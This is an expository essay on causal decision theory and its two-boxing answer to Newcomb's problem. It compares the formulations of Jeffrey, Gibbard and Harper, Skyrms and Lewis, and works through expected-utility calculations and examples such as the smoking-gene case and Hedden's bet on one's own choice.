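# Causal decision theory in Lewis, Skyrms and Sobel, and its answer to Newcomb's problem

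## What does Newcomb's problem ask of a theory of decision?

Causal decision theory is a family of theories of rational choice that judge an act by what it would bring about. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, ranks acts by how good the news would be if one learned that one was going to perform them. The two agree about most decisions. Studying, for example, is good news about the exam because it helps one pass. They can disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not help cause, and Newcomb's problem is the best-known example. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Over the next dozen years, several philosophers, including Brian Skyrms, David Lewis and Jordan Howard Sobel, rebuilt the theory of expected utility in response.

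### The problem and its numbers

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks the reader to imagine a being whose power to predict one's choices one trusts enormously. One box contains $1,000, and a second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second. The being puts the million in the second box if it predicts that she will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that she will take both. The being first makes its prediction, then prepares the box, and then the agent chooses, knowing all of this. Nozick restated the problem in 1974 for a column by Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, and added that the being also withholds the million if it predicts that she will let some random event decide for her. Most later writers make the $1,000 visible. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), for example, put it in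 a transparent box and make the other box opaque in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. Taking both boxes is called "two-boxing", and taking only the opaque one is called "one-boxing".

Nozick said only that the prediction will "almost certainly" be correct. A calculation needs a figure, and 90% will do, the rate that Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, uses. It also needs the agent's credences. A credence, written P, is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 for certainty that it is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Suppose that the agent has not made up her mind and gives credence 1/2 to each act. Four possible worlds then matter, a possible world being a complete way things might be. (Strictly, each row below covers a great many worlds, but they differ only in ways that do not affect the money.)

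| Act | Opaque box | Payoff | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Full | $1,000,000 | 0.45 |
| One box | Empty | $0 | 0.05 |
| Both boxes | Full | $1,001,000 | 0.05 |
| Both boxes | Empty | $1,000 | 0.45 |

The four rows form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, so the credences add up to 1. The agent's overall credence that the box is full is 0.45 + 0.05, or 1/2.

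### Jeffrey's formula against dominance

When Nozick wrote, the theory of decision that most philosophers knew was the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey's expected utility, V, is an average of the values of an act's possible outcomes, and each outcome counts in proportion to the agent's credence in it given the act:

V(A) = Σ P(C | A) × V(A & C)

Here A is the act, the C's are a partition of possible consequences, and P(C | A) is the credence in C conditional on A, that is, P(C & A) divided by P(A). Let money measure value. The credence that the box is full given one-boxing is 0.45 divided by 0.5, or 0.9. Given two-boxing it is 0.05 divided by 0.5, or 0.1. So:

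V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

An agent who maximises V takes one box, and with a near-infallible predictor the difference in V is huge. But one-boxing has the higher V whenever the agent's credence that the opaque box is full is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing (the ratio of the thousand to the million). If the predictor is equally accurate for both choices, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough, as many of Gardner's readers worked out. Anyone who finds a near-infallible predictor too fantastic to learn from can therefore substitute a mediocre one and still have the same problem.

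The argument for two-boxing does not rely on credences. The million is already either in the box or not. If it is, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 either way, so it "dominates" one-boxing. Nozick considered a variant in which the far side of the opaque box is transparent and somebody has been staring into it for a week, and he could not see that this made the decision significantly different. Whatever the observer sees, the agent would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

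Dominance reasoning fails in some cases, though, and anyone defending two-boxing has to say which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying affects whether he passes. Allowing dominance arguments only where the states (pass or fail, full or empty) are probabilistically independent of the acts would rule out his mistake, but it would also rule out the argument for two-boxing, since a full box is far more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

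Nozick tried this rule in 1969 and gave it up because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and if S is the father, the son will die of it too. The gene for the disease also produces a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The son is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the gene. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball on the ground that an academic career would be a sign of the gene, since the son's choice is evidence about who his father is but has no influence on it. On this view, a dominance argument is sound as long as the acts do not influence the states, however strongly the two are correlated.

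Armendt gives a similar example with numbers. A gene disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. The pleasure of a cigarette is worth 2 units and cancer −1,000. With a strong enough correlation, V is about −738 for smoking and −260 for refraining, so by Jeffrey's formula the smoker should give up the pleasure, even though doing so does nothing to prevent cancer. Jeffrey and Ellery Eells later elaborated the theory to deal with such cases, but Armendt thinks their repairs succeed only on unreasonably strong assumptions.

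Nozick cautioned that the resemblance between these clear cases and Newcomb's problem does not settle the problem, because whatever makes it unclear might also be a reason to decide it differently. Many people do find it different. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner with a resolution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The father and gene cases establish a narrower point, which is still a problem for the theory of decision. They show that a formula built only from conditional credences cannot distinguish between influencing a state and being a sign of it.

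### Two readings of "if I had taken one box"

An obvious way to account for influence is to ask what would happen if the agent did each act. A statement of the form "if A were done, C would be the case" is a counterfactual, written A □→ C. Such statements are ambiguous on the very point that must be clear in Newcomb's problem.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, illustrates the ambiguity with an example. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he were to ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, generous as usual, would help. Either conclusion can be made to sound right. The second argument is "back-tracking" because it runs from a changed present to a changed past, and then forward again. Lewis holds that people ordinarily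 follow what he calls the standard resolution of the vagueness of counterfactuals, which here means keeping the past as it was and supposing that Jim somehow overcame his pride.

Suppose an agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque box empty. On the back-tracking reading, she would have been rich if she had taken one box, because the predictor is reliable and would have foreseen that choice and put the million in. On the standard reading, she would have gone home with nothing, because the box was already empty. Lewis prefers the standard reading for reasons independent of Newcomb's problem. He analyses causation in terms of chains of counterfactual dependence. Causation ordinarily runs from earlier to later, and counterfactual dependence does so only on the standard reading. If he is right, an agent who wants to know what her act would cause has to set the back-tracking reading aside. He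 does allow exceptions to the rule that the past is held fixed, for cases such as time travel, and someone who thinks the choice really does affect the earlier prediction will not be persuaded by his preference.

### The first causal formula

In 1972 Robert Stalnaker, who had worked out a logic of such conditionals, suggested in a letter to Lewis that expected utility should use credences in counterfactuals where Jeffrey had used conditional credences. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea. Deliberation, as Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, describe it, consists in asking of each act what would happen if one performed it. They kept the letter V for Jeffrey's quantity, which measures an act's value as news, and used U for the quantity that measures how well the act serves the agent's ends. In the notation of Gallow, in *Counterfactual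 Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, the formula is

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

where the O's are the possible outcomes. On the standard reading, "if I took one box, I would get $1,000,000" is true exactly when the box is full, and so is "if I took both, I would get $1,001,000". The agent's credence in each is therefore her credence that the box is full, 1/2, and the credence that it is empty takes up the rest:

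U(one box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

U(both boxes) = 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000, as in the dominance argument. Price's *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011) shows that the gap is the same for any credence in a full box by leaving that credence as a variable. For example, an agent who is 90% sure that she will two-box has credence 0.18 in a full box, so her totals are $180,000 for one-boxing and $181,000 for two-boxing.

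The formula alone does not give this result. On the back-tracking reading, whether the predictor is right stays the same whichever act is chosen. The credence that one-boxing would bring the million is then 0.9, as is the credence that two-boxing would bring only the thousand. U is therefore 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, the same as Jeffrey's figures. So a causal theory has to specify what is held fixed when an act is supposed, and much of the later work is on this question.

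A second difficulty, which does not show up in Newcomb's problem, is that the formula assumes some definite outcome would follow from each act. Gallow's example is a $1 bet on a coin toss, offered at a price of $100. If the agent takes the bet, she loses either $99 or $100. But nobody has tossed the coin, and perhaps it is neither true that it would land heads if tossed nor true that it would land tails. An agent who thinks so gives both counterfactuals credence 0, so the sum comes to 0, and a bet sure to lose at least $99 looks no worse than declining it. The chance of heads does seem definite, where chance is the objective probability of an event at a time, as distinct from anybody's credence in it. A more general theory would therefore need to include chances.

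### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers reply that if many people play, those who take one box will win $900,000 on average, and those who take both will win $101,000. Everyone can foresee this difference, so one-boxers ask why two-boxers end up so much poorer if they are the rational ones.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replies that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because by the time they chose, there was no million for them to take. The predictor had reserved it for people it expected to act irrationally. Gibbard and Harper had already concluded that a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis's word "pre-rewarded" avoids suggesting that the choice causes the reward. Wolfgang Schwarz's post *Poor one-boxers* makes the point with smaller sums. One-boxers mostly choose between $100 and $110, and two-boxers mostly choose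 between $0 and $10, so comparing the two groups' winnings compares people who faced different options. In Gallow's later defence, *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth one's choices create over the long run, which need not match the wealth one ends up with.

Causal theorists can concede part of the taunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who expects to meet the predictor, and can still affect what it will find, has good reason to develop a disposition to one-box. Acquiring the disposition would cause the million to be there. But it does not follow that one-boxing is the better act once the box is closed.

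Lewis thought a one-boxer should not accept his reply. He argued that the two sides cannot even agree that a predictor can arrange for the irrational to get rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. If the predictor convincingly announced that it would now leave the million for whoever it predicted would make the choice with the lower V, which choice would that be?

- Suppose it is one-boxing. Then the million goes to predicted one-boxers, so one-boxing makes a full box almost certain and two-boxing makes it almost certainly empty. But that gives one-boxing the higher V.
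- Suppose it is two-boxing. Then the million goes to predicted two-boxers, and two-boxing has the higher V.
- Suppose the two are tied. Then the predictor never leaves the million, and two-boxing is ahead by $1,000.

No game can openly offer a large reward for V-irrational choices, because any supposition about which choice is V-irrational contradicts itself. The prospect of a large enough reward for a choice makes that choice V-rational, so V-irrationality can be rewarded only by surprise. U-irrational choices can be rewarded openly, because learning how the predictor fills the box does not make its contents depend causally on the choice. Some people objected that an agent who is sure she will do the V-rational thing could convince herself to two-box, which would make the contradictory game possible after all. Lewis answered that an agent who is already certain what she will do has stopped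 deliberating, and that V no longer ranks her options, since conditional credence is undefined for an act with credence 0.

Lewis called the dispute "a standoff". Two-boxers can consistently hold that the one-boxers' wealth proves nothing, and one-boxers that it proves a great deal. Lewis seems right that both positions are consistent. The taunt that one-boxers end up richer counts against two-boxing only for someone who already thinks that the statistics of winners should guide the choice, and Lewis's reply to it relies on counterfactuals that one-boxers decline to use.

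### From Stalnaker's letter to Lewis's paper

The causal theories took shape within about ten years, and for much of that time they were unpublished. Stalnaker wrote his letter in 1972, but it was not printed until 1981. Gibbard and Harper's paper circulated as a discussion paper in January 1976 and was published in 1978. Also in 1978, Sobel had a long manuscript, *Probability, Chance, and Choice*, with a theory based on what is now called imaging, which moves each world's credence to the worlds that would result if the act were done. Lewis gave the talk behind "Why Ain'cha Rich?" that November at a conference in Pittsburgh. Skyrms's book *Causal Necessity* followed in 1980 and used a partition of the factors outside the agent's influence instead of counterfactuals. Lewis's *Causal decision theory* appeared in 1981 and used "dependency hypotheses" about how the things the agent cares about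 depend on her act. Lewis had read the others by then, and he thought that all the versions, including his own, shared a single idea and differed mostly in wording and emphasis.

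## How does Skyrms reach two-boxing with factors outside the agent's influence?

Under Skyrms's rule in *Causal Necessity*, an agent separates the factors her act might influence from those it cannot. For each act, she works out how good it would be under every possible combination of the factors she cannot influence, then averages these values, weighting each by her credence in that combination.

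### The K-expectation rule

Each combination is a K. For Skyrms, a K is a maximally specific description of the factors that lie outside the agent's influence when she decides and that make a causal difference to how her act turns out. Exactly one such description is true, so the K's form a partition, the K-partition. The C's are a partition of possible consequences, which the act may influence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the C's need not be full descriptions. The rule is

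U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | A & K) × V(A & C & K)]

where the outer sum is over the K's and the inner sum is over the C's. Skyrms calls this quantity the act's K-expectation and holds that a rational agent maximises it.

Armendt shows how close this is to Jeffrey's theory. By the probability axioms, Jeffrey's V can also be calculated one K at a time:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × [Σ P(C | A & K) × V(A & C & K)]

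This always gives the same number as Jeffrey's original formula. Skyrms's only change is to replace P(K | A), the agent's credence in K given the act, with P(K), the agent's unconditional credence in K. U and V agree when the act is no evidence about K, because the two credences are then equal. U and V differ when the act is evidence for a K that it does not help cause.

Like Jeffrey, Skyrms still uses the agent's credence in each consequence conditional on the act. This isn't a problem if the K's are specific enough. Once a K is fixed, the act gives no further evidence about relevant factors outside the agent's influence, so any remaining correlation between the act and a consequence reflects the act's influence.

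In Newcomb's problem, the relevant factor outside the agent's influence is what the opaque box contains. Let K1 be "the box is empty" and K2 "the box is full". Each act has a certain payoff given each K, so the inner sum is just that payoff:

U(one box) = P(K1) × 0 + P(K2) × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = P(K1) × 1,000 + P(K2) × 1,001,000

If P(K2) is 0.5, the totals are 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing, the same as Gibbard and Harper's formula gives. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves 1,000 × (P(K1) + P(K2)), which is 1,000 because the two credences add up to 1. Two-boxing therefore comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the agent thinks is in the box. If she used P(K2 | A) instead, which is 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing, she would get Jeffrey's totals of 900,000 and 101,000.

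Armendt's smoking case works the same way, although the consequences are uncertain even given a K. The K's are having the gene and not having it. On Armendt's figures, the credence in cancer is 0.845 with the gene and 0.155 without it, whether or not the agent smokes. Smoking raises the credence that the agent enjoys the cigarette from 0.05 to 0.95, and the pleasure is worth 2 units, so smoking is better by 1.8 units for any credence in the gene, whereas by Jeffrey's formula it was worse by about 478.

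### Two ways to choose the wrong partition

The rule gives these answers only with a suitable partition. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem uses "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is incorrect". This may look like a sensible choice, since her act is no evidence about either: the predictor is right 90% of the time about one-boxers and about two-boxers alike. The payoffs are:

| Act | Prediction correct | Prediction incorrect |
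|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

With credence 0.9 in a correct prediction, the same rule gives

U(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

U(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

and recommends one-boxing. The figures match Jeffrey's because the credence in a correct prediction is the same with or without the condition that she does a particular act, so Skyrms's change makes no difference.

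The mistake is to treat the correctness of the prediction as outside the agent's influence. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, so her choice determines whether the prediction is correct. If the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction correct and taking both makes it incorrect. If it is empty, the reverse holds. Holding correctness fixed while comparing the two acts requires letting the contents of the box vary with the act, as on the back-tracking reading of the counterfactuals.

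A partition can also fail by leaving out a relevant factor. If the agent's only K's are "rain tomorrow" and "no rain tomorrow", they are outside her influence, but her credence that the box is full given one-boxing and rain is still 0.9, and the totals are again 900,000 and 101,000. The correlation that Skyrms removed from the outer credences remains in the inner ones. The K's therefore have to be maximally specific about the relevant factors.

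### When the agent is unsure what causes what

People often do not know which factors they can influence. The solution, which Armendt takes from Skyrms and traces back to Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), is to include this uncertainty in the partition. The agent cannot influence which causal hypothesis is true, and each hypothesis has its own list of relevant factors outside her influence. She therefore conjoins each hypothesis with the factors that matter if it is true, and uses the conjunctions as her K's. Armendt's smoker, for example, might divide his credence among the story about the gene, the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer, and the hypothesis that aliens are running cancer experiments on smokers.

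Skyrms's procedure can also recommend one-boxing. Suppose the agent has credence p that the game is rigged, meaning that somebody secretly changes the contents of the box to match her choice after she makes it. She then needs three K's: the game is rigged, it is honest with the box full, and it is honest with the box empty. If the game is rigged, one-boxing brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so one-boxing is better by $999,000. If it is honest, two-boxing is better by $1,000. The two acts have equal U when p is 0.001, so an agent who is more than 0.1% confident that her choice affects the contents should take one box even by Skyrms's rule.

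So the rule recommends two-boxing only to an agent who is almost certain that she cannot influence what is in the opaque box. Philosophers stipulate this near-certainty when they state the problem. A real person might well have more doubt, and some of the intuitive appeal of one-boxing may come from that doubt.

### Eells's objections and Armendt's theorem

Eells (1982), defending Jeffrey's approach in *Rational Decision and Causality*, made two objections that Armendt tries to answer. One is that the theory demands too much causal understanding. To find a K-partition, an agent has to understand what it is for a state to be outside her influence and for a state to be causally relevant to whether an act has some outcome. Eells thought these relations were too subtle for a useful theory of decision to rely on, even a theory of how people ought to decide.

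The other objection was that Skyrms's theory, unlike Jeffrey's, had no representation theorem. Such a theorem starts from axioms about preference, for example that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. It proves that if an agent's preferences obey the axioms, some credences and utilities reproduce those preferences when combined by the theory's rule. Eells argued that without such a theorem, nothing guaranteed that Skyrms's rule would apply widely.

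Armendt supplies the theorem by adapting a formal theory that Peter Fishburn published in 1973. Its basic notion is conditional preference, which is how much an agent wants one thing under the hypothesis that another is true. This differs from how much she wants both. For example, under the hypothesis that he is in hospital with a serious illness, Armendt wants medical insurance much more than he wants to be in hospital with that illness under the hypothesis that he is insured, though in both cases he would be ill in hospital and insured.

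There are eleven axioms, which cover preferences among propositions and among lotteries over propositions. If an agent satisfies them, her preferences fix her credences uniquely, and fix her utilities except for the choice of a zero and a unit. It also follows that, for any partition of B's under which she has the relevant preferences,

U(A) = Σ P(B) × U(A, B)

where U(A, B) is the utility of A under the hypothesis B. The weights are already unconditional credences, as in Skyrms's rule. What is missing is a way to calculate U(A, B) from the act's possible consequences. Armendt shows that the formula becomes Skyrms's rule if the K's and C's meet two conditions:

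- Once the agent supposes that K is true, supposing also that she does A makes no difference to how much she wants A.
- Once she supposes that she does A, that K is true and that C results, she wants A exactly as much as she wants A, K and C together. In effect, the C's must describe everything about the results that she cares about.

The condition on the K's identifies a suitable partition. In general, if the agent supposes that she will take both boxes, she wants that option less, because the opaque box is then likely to be empty. But if she has already supposed that the box is empty, supposing that she will take both adds nothing relevant, so the contents of the box meet the condition.

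The correctness of the prediction fails this test. If an undecided agent supposes only that the prediction is correct, her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.5, and two-boxing has a utility of 501,000. If she also supposes that she takes both boxes, the opaque box must be empty, and the utility drops to 1,000.

Armendt provides the theorem Eells demanded, but its axioms are strong. They require an agent to rank endlessly many lotteries, and Armendt concedes that no human's preferences are that rich. He prefers to read the axioms as describing a structure that rational preferences should fit into.

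His answer to the complaint about causal understanding seems less complete. An agent can run his test without defining influence or causal relevance, but she must say how much she would want to take both boxes under the hypothesis that the prediction is correct and she takes only one. It is hard to see how she could do so without already having a view about whether her choice affects the boxes' contents. Armendt would probably accept this, since he thinks a partition is right for a decision when it fits the agent's own beliefs and preferences about it. The theory then relies on her causal beliefs, whatever they are, and does not require an account of causation.

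### Skyrms's own account of counterfactuals

Unlike Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms chose not to start from counterfactuals, and Gallow quotes his reason as "the ambiguity of subjunctive conditionals". Lewis dealt with the ambiguity by arguing that one reading is standard. Skyrms preferred to state first that the factors outside the agent's influence are held fixed, and then to define the counterfactuals he needed.

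On his analysis, "if A were done, the chance of C would be x" is true when A and the factors outside the agent's influence together determine a chance of x for C. Her credence in the plain counterfactual "if A were done, C would be the case" should equal the chance she expects C to have, given A and those factors. To find it, she takes the chance of C given A under each K and averages these chances, using her credences in the K's as weights. Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, gives an example with a coin that nobody flipped. Someone who divides her credence evenly between a 30% and a 60% chance of heads should be 45% confident that the coin would have landed heads if flipped. (Skyrms himself wrote of "propensities", and later authors have substituted chances.)

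In Newcomb's problem, the chance of getting the million by taking one box is 1 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty. The expected chance is therefore the agent's credence that the box is full, 0.5, as on the standard reading. The analysis also handles the $1 bet on a coin toss at a price of $100, because it doesn't require a fact about how the coin would land. A fair coin has a 0.5 chance of each result, so the bet has an expected value of −$99.50, and the agent should decline it.

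The chances in this analysis cannot be statistical frequencies, because frequencies would bring back the confusion between causes and signs. Schwarz considers an act that is evidence of a disease but neither causes nor cures it. Most people who do the act have the disease, but a healthy person would stay healthy after doing it, and a sick person would stay sick. The relevant chance is therefore 0 or 1, and its expected value is the agent's credence that she has the disease.

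Given this analysis, Skyrms said that he could accept both Gibbard and Harper's theory and Lewis's extension of it to counterfactuals about chances. Much later, in *The core theory of subjunctive conditionals*, Skyrms (2013) compared accounts based on conditional probability with accounts based on a selection function, which picks out what would be the case if the antecedent were true. He concluded that the two kinds of account are different ways of calculating the same quantity.

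Schultheis, however, argues that the link between counterfactuals and expected chance cannot hold for every rational credence function. An agent who knows that a coin is fair and was never flipped has credence 0.5 that it would have landed heads if flipped. If she learned that this counterfactual was true, her credence in it would rise to 1, and the link would require her to be certain that the chance of heads had been 1. If she learned that it was false, she would have to be certain that the chance had been 0. Since it is either true or false, she should already be certain that the chance was 1 or 0, which contradicts her knowledge that the coin is fair. Schultheis proposes a weaker principle on which the proposition a counterfactual expresses depends on the context.

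The argument threatens the connection Skyrms drew between his own theory and those of Gibbard and Harper and of Lewis, since he accepted theirs only on his analysis of the conditionals. It does not affect the K-expectation rule, which an agent can follow using only credences in K's and in consequences, without any credences in counterfactuals.

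## How does Lewis reach two-boxing with dependency hypotheses?

Lewis's formula looks almost the same as Skyrms's, but the K's in his partition describe how far an agent's influence extends, whereas Skyrms's describe the factors she cannot influence.

### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis defines a dependency hypothesis as a maximally specific proposition about how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present act. One of his examples concerns a cat, Bruce, who may purr loudly or softly. Gallow quotes Lewis as saying that one hypothesis gives him "full control" over the purring. To fill in the example, suppose that Lewis can either brush Bruce or stroke him. On one hypothesis, Bruce would purr loudly if brushed and softly if stroked. On another, he would purr loudly either way. Lewis may not know which hypothesis is true, and nothing he does now can change which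 one is true, even if the true one gives him full control over the purring.

Exactly one dependency hypothesis is true, so they form a partition, and the rule is to maximise

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

where V is Jeffrey's quantity. V(A & K) is therefore the average value of the worlds in which the agent does A and K is true, weighted by her credence in each world given A and K. As in Skyrms's rule, the weights on the K's are unconditional credences, so the formula leaves out the act's value as news. Lewis's complaint about Jeffrey's theory, in the opening paragraph of his 1981 paper, was that it recommends "managing the news" about matters the agent has no control over.

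Lewis's main thesis is that agents should maximise U, calculated with dependency hypotheses. His second, more tentative thesis is about what those hypotheses are. A probabilistic full pattern is a set of counterfactuals, one for each available act, each giving the chances there would be if the agent did that act. Lewis claimed that the conjunction of the counterfactuals in any such pattern is a dependency hypothesis. He also accepted, "not without misgivings", that every dependency hypothesis is such a conjunction. Gallow thinks the misgivings were about acts for which there may be no fact about what the chances would be.

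Because the two theses are separate, philosophers who reject Lewis's counterfactual account of causation can accept the main thesis and supply their own account of dependence.

The chances in a pattern need not cover everything. They are chances of states distinct from the act, such as how loudly Bruce purrs. The states must be detailed enough that, given the act and the state, a dependency hypothesis adds nothing the agent cares about. If her credences follow the chances, then

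V(A & K) = Σ ch(S) × V(A & S)

where the S's are the states and ch(S) is the chance that S would have, according to K, if she did A.

### Why the counterfactuals are about chances

On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, "if A were done, C would be the case" is true when C holds in all the worlds where A is done that are most similar to the actual one. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, uses a fair coin that nobody has flipped to explain a difficulty this creates. Worlds where the coin lands heads seem just as similar to the actual world as worlds where it lands tails. If they are tied, it is neither true that the coin would land heads if flipped nor true that it would land tails. Lewis thought this objection "decisive" against the principle that one of these two counterfactuals must be true.

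This is why Gibbard and Harper's formula values Gallow's coin bet, which costs $100 and pays $1 on heads, at 0. Lewis's version gives the same answer as Skyrms's analysis. An agent who knows that the coin is fair gives credence 1 to a dependency hypothesis on which heads and tails would each have a chance of 0.5 if she bet:

U(bet) = 1 × [0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100)] = −99.5

Where all the relevant chances are 0 or 1, Lewis's totals are the same as Gibbard and Harper's.

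### Newcomb's problem, with and without a chancy box

In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes two dependency hypotheses seriously:

- K1 (the opaque box is empty): if she took one box, the chance of getting $0 would be 1, and if she took both, the chance of getting $1,000 would be 1.
- K2 (the opaque box is full): if she took one box, the chance of getting $1,000,000 would be 1, and if she took both, the chance of getting $1,001,000 would be 1.

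In other patterns, the contents of the box would vary with her choice. She gives these credence 0 because she is sure she cannot affect the contents. With credence 0.5 in each of the other two, the totals are again 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing.

A variant, invented here as an illustration, shows what the chances add. Suppose that a full box has an unreliable lock, which opens with a chance of 0.9 whichever act she chooses. If it stays shut, she gets nothing from that box. Given K2, one-boxing is now worth 0.9 × 1,000,000, or 900,000, and two-boxing is worth 901,000. So:

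U(one box) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 900,000 = 450,000

U(both boxes) = 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 901,000 = 451,000

Two-boxing is still ahead by $1,000. If there is no fact about whether the lock would open, Gibbard and Harper's formula also ranks two-boxing higher, but its totals are 0 for one-boxing and 500 for two-boxing, because it counts only the cases in which the box is empty. An agent who used the formula would accept $600 to walk away from a game worth about $450,000.

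These results require the agent to use the credences she has before she treats her choice as evidence. Andy Egan argued in 2007 that she should instead evaluate each act with the causal beliefs she would have after learning she had done it. Fusco shows that this proposal turns a counterfactual theory into Jeffrey's. Given that an act is done, "if it were done, the chances would be such-and-such" is true exactly when the chances are such-and-such, so the agent's credence in the counterfactual given the act equals her credence in those chances given the act. In Newcomb's problem, her credence that one-boxing would bring the million, given that she takes one box, is 0.9, and the totals are Jeffrey's 900,000 and 101,000. Gibbard and Harper had proved this for their own theory, and Fusco extends the proof to Lewis's chance counterfactuals. Lewis never updated on the act, so the result doesn't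 refute him, but he cannot adopt Egan's amendment and still recommend two-boxing.

### When Lewis and Skyrms must agree

In the original problem, Skyrms's K's ("the box is empty" and "the box is full") are true in the same worlds as Lewis's. In other cases, Skyrms's partition can be finer than Lewis's. Suppose the unreliable lock might be electronic or mechanical, and each kind opens with a chance of 0.9. The kind of lock is a causally relevant factor outside the agent's influence, so Skyrms has two K's for a full box. Lewis has only one, since the pattern of chances is the same for both kinds.

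The difference does not affect the totals. If the agent's credences are 0.3 in a full box with an electronic lock and 0.2 in a full box with a mechanical one, Skyrms's K's contribute 0.3 × 900,000 + 0.2 × 900,000 = 450,000 to the value of one-boxing, and Lewis's K contributes the same amount, 0.5 × 900,000 = 450,000.

Gallow proves this in general, on three conditions:

- Every K is compatible with every available act, and together they determine the chances.
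- The agent's credences, given an act and a K, equal those chances.
- One partition refines the other, so that each K in the coarser partition is a union of K's in the finer one.

If a finer K lies inside a coarser one, every world in which the agent does A and the finer K is true is also a world in which she does A and the coarser K is true, so the chances are the same under both. Her credences follow the chances, so V(A & K) is also the same for both. Her credences in the finer K's inside a coarser K add up to her credence in the coarser one, so the two sums are equal.

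The chances in this proof should be chances of the outcomes the agent cares about. Gallow's formal statement uses chances of all propositions, which is too strong. The second condition would then require the chance that the lock is electronic to be 1 when it is electronic, and the chance that it is mechanical to be 1 when it is mechanical. The chances could not be the same in both cases, so the theorem would cover only identical partitions. The same steps work with chances of outcomes alone.

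The second condition depends on Lewis's Principal Principle. If someone knows that the chance of an event is x, her credence in the event should also be x, unless she has "inadmissible" evidence. Evidence is inadmissible if it bears on the outcome of a chance process other than through its chance, as a glimpse of the result in a reliable crystal ball would.

### A bet on one's own choice

Hedden argued in 2023 that a theory based on counterfactuals is better than causal decision theory as he understood it from Lewis and Skyrms. In one of his cases, an agent chooses between two bets on Q, the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that she takes bet A. She is almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

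| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| Bet B | wins $10 | loses $1 |

If she takes bet A, Q is almost certainly true, and she wins $1. If she takes bet B, Q is false, and she loses $1. But whether or not Q is true, B leaves her $9 better off than A. Hedden reasoned that because the initial state and the laws are beyond her control, Q and its negation are dependency hypotheses, so causal decision theory must forbid bet A.

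Gallow replies that this confuses Lewis's definition with Skyrms's. Lewis's hypotheses are about how things depend on the act, and he required each to be compatible with every option. Q is incompatible with taking B, because the agent cannot take B if the laws and the initial state entail that she takes A. The $10 prize is therefore impossible, V(B & Q) is undefined, and B does not dominate A. Gallow thinks Skyrms should also exclude Q, since a factor outside the agent's influence would stay as it is whatever she did.

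What Lewis's theory then recommends depends on what would have been different if she had chosen otherwise. Some philosophers think that the distant past would have differed microscopically. On that view, A would win $1 and B would lose $1, so she should take A. Lewis instead keeps the past as it was and supposes a small local breach of the actual laws. This gives two dependency hypotheses:

- If she in fact takes A, then A would win $1 and B would lose $1.
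- If she in fact takes B, then A would lose $10 and B would lose $1. Had she taken A, it would have been through a one-off exception, and Lewis counts only regularities as laws. The laws would not have entailed her choice, so Q would still have been false.

Let p be her credence that she will take A. Then U(A) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10), or 11p − 10, and U(B) = −1. Bet A is better if p is above 9/11, about 82%, and B is better if p is below it. On this theory, an agent who starts out expecting to take B should take it, although she is sure to lose $1. Gallow defends this advice on the ground that such an agent also believes that A would have lost $10. Hedden's own theory would lead to the same advice given the same counterfactuals, so the case gives no reason to prefer it to Lewis's.

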